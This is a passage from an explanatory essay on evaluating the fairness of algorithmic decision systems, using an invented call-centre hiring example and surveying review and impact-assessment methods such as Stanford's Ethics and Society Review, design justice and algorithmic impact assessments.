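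The company considers two alternatives. One is a work sample, a simulated customer enquiry that applicants can answer on any phone. The other is a lottery, in which a recruiter draws names from everyone who meets the basic requirements. Few companies would want to hire this way, but comparing the software with a lottery shows how much it improves on chance.

Evaluators guided by discrimination law will look at race, sex and disability. Applicants and job-centre advisers might also mention people who have only a phone and no quiet room to record in. Combinations of characteristics matter too. Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* retells a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous, in which Black women sued General Motors. The court found no discrimination against women in general, because the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people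 in general, so the women had no claim. But evaluators who look at combinations may have too little data on each one. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and the presence or absence of a disability make 20 combinations, so a trial of 1,000 people would have an average of only 50 in each.

The company cannot tell from its records which method is best, because they don't show how rejected applicants would have done. So it invites 1,000 applicants, 600 with a computer at home and 400 with only a phone, to take both tests and then work a paid trial day. Supervisors who have not seen the scores judge that half of each group can do the job. The company can choose 250 people for a final interview under each method. An interview costs £100, the video screen £2 per applicant and the work sample £6 per applicant.

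| Invented figures | AI-scored video | Work sample | Lottery (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants with a computer who get an interview (of 300) | 120 (40%) | 135 (45%) | 75 (25%) |
| Capable applicants with only a phone who get an interview (of 200) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) |
| Interviews with people who cannot do the job | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| Cost per capable applicant found | £169 | £144 | £200 |

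The video screen finds 160 capable people and the lottery finds 125, but capable applicants with only a phone would do better under the lottery. A company that compared only the totals would miss this and buy the software. The work sample is better than either for both groups, and it costs less per capable person found because fewer interviews go to people who cannot do the job. In a trial of this size, chance could easily explain the work sample's 5-point gap between the groups, but not the video screen's 20-point gap.

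Real results are seldom so convenient, and people disagree about what is fair. Someone who cares only about equal chances would choose the lottery over the work sample, even though it would cut a capable phone user's chance of an interview from 40 to 25 percent. Someone else might want interviews to go to the two groups in proportion to their numbers, regardless of the trial day's results. No procedure can settle these disagreements, but an evaluation can produce the rates for every group under every design, so that the seller doesn't quietly settle them by choosing which measure to publish.

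### How much of the setting to include

The trial might come out differently in another town. If a library there lends computers and quiet rooms, 38 percent of capable applicants who have only a phone at home might be interviewed under the video screen. An evaluator who tested the screen only in that town would see almost no gap. The company should therefore run the comparison in at least two of the places where it hires.

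*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues, describes five "traps" that come from judging a system apart from its setting. The call-centre company could fall into all of them. It would fall into the framing trap if it tested the score but ignored the recruiter who reads it, and into the portability trap if it used a screen built for a different job or country. The formalism trap is treating fairness as a formula, when an applicant may care more about getting a reason and a chance to object. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people may change their behaviour because of the software, for example by not applying at all if they expect a machine to judge them. The company would fall into the solutionism trap if it assumed that the answer must be technical and never considered the lottery or an ordinary interview.

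Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, think such warnings are useful but give model builders too little detailed guidance. The comparison also has no natural stopping point, because every setting is part of a larger one. A workable rule is to keep widening the comparison until nothing outside it seems likely to change which design is best.

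For hiring, that may mean looking beyond one employer, because no employer could discover from its own trial how likely an applicant is to be rejected by all of them. Suppose a capable applicant with only a phone applies to ten companies, and each company's screen gives her a 20 percent chance of an interview. If the screens make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject her is about 11 percent (0.8 to the tenth power). If all ten companies use the same screen and it scores her the same way each time, the chance is 80 percent.

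### Who decides, and when

Somebody must be able to act on the results. The manager who chose the video screen is a poor judge of whether to scrap it, so the company should give the decision to someone else and set the limits before the trial. It might agree to reject any screen that gives capable people in any group a worse chance than a lottery would. The contract also has to let the company leave without a large penalty, or the decision will come too late to matter.

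After release, applicants will learn what the screening software rewards, and the seller will update it. The company can keep checking the software by interviewing a few dozen applicants a year, chosen at random from those it rejected, and hiring the good ones. Otherwise, the company would again know only about the people the software passed.

This last step partly answers the Collingridge dilemma, because the company can still change course once it knows more about the effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct rather than trying to forecast everything. For the call-centre company, that could mean signing a one-year contract and keeping recruiters who can still select people without the software. This flexibility costs money, since a longer contract would probably be cheaper and the recruiters need salaries, but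 it is worth paying for when the company is unsure of the effects and a mistake would do serious harm.

The dilemma is also a reason to evaluate more than once. Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that different kinds of impact become visible at different times, and that an assessment before release has to rely on earlier uses and laboratory tests. An early review can catch a bad objective, but the effect on people who stop applying will show only later.

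Some evidence suggests that late review changes little. AI conferences let reviewers flag a paper for ethical problems, usually after its authors have collected the data and run most of the experiments. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 flagged papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from one large conference and later appeared elsewhere. Of these, 217 showed no change related to the concern, and in another 153 the authors had mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76 papers, or 17 percent, had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or the removal of information that identified people. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

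These figures leave out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, so they may understate the effect. They also do not show that earlier review works better, because every paper in the sample was reviewed at the same late stage. Nishi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that projects undergo an ethics review before the main work begins and that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

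### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford University has reviewed AI projects at that early stage since 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review covers the effects on society that the Common Rule excludes from ordinary review boards' decisions. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Researchers seeking a grant from a Stanford AI institute had to describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say which design decisions would reduce them. After the institute picked the projects it hoped to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each statement. The institute released no money until the review was complete.

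The panel considered 41 proposals that year. It asked for more work on all 6 large projects and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all.

One of the large projects planned AI tutoring systems. The panel pointed out that software rewarded for keeping pupils engaged over the long term might learn to concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at high risk of dropping out, who often come from poor families. The panel had found a possible inequality in the system's objective before anyone had built it. The researchers promised to work with experts in educational equity, test the tutor with diverse groups and design it for classrooms with a teacher present. The panel accepted a weaker promise from another team, which wanted to detect stress at work and agreed to explain the privacy protections of its design in every paper.

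The leaders of 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58 percent of them said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects whose leaders did not reply, the share falls to about 38 percent. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The survey is fair evidence that the review made people reconsider their plans, but it did not measure whether anyone outside the university was better off.

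Stanford HAI (2024), which requires the review, told the National Science Foundation that it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by late 2024. Researchers or panel members had raised the risk of worsening inequities in 60 percent of projects and the risk of bias in 80 percent. These figures count concerns, many of which may never come true, but they show that people can usefully discuss inequality before a system exists, when, according to Collingridge's dilemma, its effects are hard to predict. Stanford HAI still asked applicants for a one-page statement in its *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*.

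In its first year the panel consisted entirely of academics. Bernstein and colleagues called the absence of people from affected communities an obvious limitation.

### Four methods that supply parts of the procedure

*Value sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s, asks designers to consider human values throughout their work. They identify the people a system affects, including those who never use it, study what these people care about, and examine how technical features help or hinder it. In one early project, researchers changed the Mozilla web browser so that people could more easily see when websites were storing cookies on their computers. This shows that the method can produce a different design, though the change was made by researchers, not by a company with revenue at stake.

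Fish and Stark report an objection from JafariNaimi and colleagues that such methods wrongly treat identifying a value and applying it as separate tasks. The call-centre company, for example, might sincerely adopt "fairness" as a value and discover what it requires only when capable people with phones start failing.

A bigger problem is that the people who use these tools often cannot change the product. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and a colleague objected to helping a client involved in harming migrant families. A senior executive told her, in effect, to do her job, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine had noticed the problem and spoken up, as someone using the method should, but the client still got its software. Wong concludes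 that reformers should redesign companies' internal processes rather than only give individual workers more tools.

*Design justice* is more concerned with who does the designing. It grew out of a 2015 workshop in Detroit with 30 designers, artists, technologists and community organisers. Costanza-Chock defines it as both a field that studies how design distributes risks, harms and benefits among groups of people and a movement to distribute them more equally. Its principles put the people a design affects at the centre of the process, with the designer as a facilitator. Designers are also expected to look for what already works in a community before they propose anything new, which is a good way to find the non-digital alternative. In the call centre, someone would probably have mentioned the lack of quiet rooms before the company paid for a trial. It is harder to say whether products made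 this way generally leave smaller gaps, because that would require comparing similar products designed with and without such participation.

Participation can also be for show. Amsterdam took some of its Participation Council's advice on Smart Check but ran the pilot against the council's wishes. An organisation serious about participation can pay people for their time, publish what they asked for and how it replied, and tell them at the start which decisions they can overturn. Parvin argues that including more people is necessary but not sufficient, because designers still need to be able to reason about ethical uncertainty themselves. Participants may disagree, and some of the people affected will never take part.

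*Constructive technology assessment* began in the Netherlands in the 1980s as an attempt to use ideas about a technology's effects while developing it, instead of reporting on those effects afterwards. Organisers hold workshops for developers, users, regulators and critics, who often discuss several scenarios of how the technology might spread. The method suits technologies that do not exist yet, and participants discussing a scenario might well have noticed the problem of ten employers using the same screen. But a company does not have to change its plans in response to a workshop. If a developer later changes a product, it is difficult to tell whether the workshop was the reason.

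In an *algorithmic impact assessment*, an organisation documents a system's likely effects, usually before using it. Unlike the other three, it is often compulsory. Canadian federal agencies that automate decisions have to complete a questionnaire, and its weighted scores place the system on one of four levels. Higher levels require stricter safeguards.

| Method | Who takes part | Evidence that it changed a product | What it adds to the procedure |
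|---|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design | Designers, who study users and others affected | Researchers' own projects and prototypes | Naming affected groups; linking features to effects |
| Design justice | Affected communities, with designers as facilitators | Hard to separate from other influences | Alternatives and groups that outsiders would miss |
| Constructive technology assessment | Developers, users, regulators and critics | Hard to trace from a workshop to a product | Thinking about wider effects early |
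| Algorithmic impact assessment | Mainly the organisation that builds or uses the system | Little, unless someone can order changes | A written record and, sometimes, a duty to act |

None of these methods requires building two designs and measuring who gains from each. Adding that comparison to them is more useful than inventing a fifth method.

### What an impact assessment counts

Impact assessments are the most likely of the four to become a routine legal duty, so what they leave out matters. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which an assessment measures in their place. For example, an environmental assessment measures pollutants in a river, while the harm is a child's illness or a family's ruined crops. Regulators need something they can measure and compare, so some substitute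 is unavoidable. But whoever chooses the measure also decides which harms an organisation has to answer for.

Metcalf and colleagues give the example of an assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 of its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The report listed impacts on rights such as security and privacy, but it mentioned genocide only twice and left out the flight of about 650,000 Rohingya to Bangladesh, a refugee crisis that critics accused Facebook of helping to cause. Although the report described the harm badly, Facebook removed accounts connected with the Myanmar military partly because of it and partly because of public pressure.

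Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment can hold anyone accountable only if the organisation submits it to a separate body that can order changes. A company that judges its own assessment will gradually come to define what the rules mean. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* also argues that companies worried about profit and legal liability are unlikely to consider social effects early, but that their records will probably help lawmakers learn what to require later. Publicity can bring changes without such a body, as it probably did after the face-analysis audit, but only if someone finds the problem and newspapers choose to cover it.

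Metcalf and colleagues cite critics who call Canada's scored questionnaire shallow. It includes questions such as whether the stakes are very high and whether the effects are reversible, but doesn't require an account of how the system works. It would also be a poor guide to design, because the video screen and the work sample might well get the same score. Both are used to make the same decision about the same people, but one leaves a gap of 20 points and the other a gap of 5.

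In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared what visitor visa applicants wrote on Reddit with a completed Canadian assessment of software that sorts applications by risk. The official documents emphasised transparency and safeguards, but applicants could not tell what officials wanted and tried to work it out from one another's results. Nationality shaped their experience in ways that a uniform procedure does not reveal. Waiting was itself a burden, which the assessment did not adequately count. People who post on Reddit are not typical of all applicants, and those with bad experiences may post more. But the agency could survey applicants cheaply and use the results to decide what to measure.

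### Judging a whole class of systems

If systems of one kind nearly always fail, testing them one at a time wastes effort and exposes people to harm. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make this case against predictive optimization, which uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and decides what happens to her based on the prediction. A college uses predictive optimization if it predicts applicants' first-year grades this way and admits those with the best predictions, but not if it admits everyone above a fixed test score. Robodebt was not predictive optimization either, because it made no predictions.

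Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and collected 47 systems that might fit the definition. They studied eight important ones, including a hiring platform from HireVue, and checked each for seven flaws.

Their most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss his hearing and jail him, when help getting there would have been enough. Developers may also choose to predict a poor substitute for what matters, as they did when they used cost in place of need in the hospital software. The people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on. Many events in a person's life are hard to predict with any data, and accuracy may vary between groups. A proper appeals system may use up the savings that justified the software. People also change their behaviour to suit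 the score, for instance by filling a CV with words from the job description.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system, though in more than half of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and they supply 27 questions for the developer to answer. This would shift the usual burden of proof from rejected applicants to the seller of the video screening tool, who would have to show that it predicts job performance.

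They also claim that the flaws are inherent and that developers cannot remove them without losing what makes the approach attractive. The evidence for this is weaker. They chose the eight systems for their consequences, not at random, so these systems may be worse than average. One of the eight is the hospital software, and the version that predicted illness instead of cost was still predictive optimization. That change greatly reduced the most harmful flaw, though it did not fix all of them.

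A flawed prediction may also be better than the alternative. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a system might be legitimate if nothing better is available. They would also demand less justification for a travel advertisement than for jailing someone before trial. With these qualifications, their argument is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers where the stakes are high. Evaluators would still need to compare designs, because developers can best meet that burden by showing that their system does better than a simple rule or a trained person.

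### Too many uses, and too high a cost

The same language model may write poems and rank job applicants. Its developer cannot run a trial for every use, and many uses will be unknown until customers invent them. This is a sound objection to asking for one verdict on a general-purpose model. It is much weaker against evaluating a particular customer's use, since a company that ranks applicants with the model is using it for one purpose on a definite group of people. The developer can still measure whatever stays the same across uses, such as what the model costs to use in each language, and can study a few uses that are common or that affect people's jobs, homes and health.

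Cost is a harder problem. Suppose a trial like the one above costs a seller £150,000. A large seller that screens 3 million applicants a year can recover this in the first year by charging 5 pence more per applicant. A small seller that screens 30,000 would have to add £5 to a product that sells for £2. If the law required the same trial from both, the small seller would probably stop selling its product, and more employers would use the same screen and so make the same mistakes.

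Exempting small sellers would protect competition but not the applicants screened by their products. It would be better for a public body to run shared trials, testing several products in the same way on the same volunteers, and to charge sellers according to their size. The testing requirement could also depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so that a tool for scheduling interviews would need no trial.

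### What to ask of each party

A model developer knows the objective, the data and the designs it rejected, so it can publish how performance and cost differ between languages and groups, which alternatives it tried, and how those alternatives changed the gaps. Outsiders also need access to earlier versions for long enough to compare them with new ones. When an update might change who benefits, the developer should tell its customers before they find out from complaints. It cannot reasonably promise that no customer will use the model to widen inequality.

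An organisation that deploys a system knows what the system is for and can see what happens to people, so it should carry out the comparison and include the option of not using the system. For the call-centre company, this means testing the work sample and the lottery as well as the video screen, and recording results by group with applicants' consent. The company should also name a person who can switch the video screen off, tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and give them someone to appeal to. A small employer could instead rely on a public trial of the same product, if its jobs and applicants are similar to those in the trial.

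Unlike either of them, a public authority can require companies to share data, check whether many employers are rejecting the same person, and order companies to change a system or stop using it. It can also fund shared trials and pay participants for their time. When the authority itself deploys the system, as with welfare software, another body has to hold these powers. Robodebt's watchdogs failed to stop it, so that body needs access to the calculation and the legal power to suspend it while a dispute continues.
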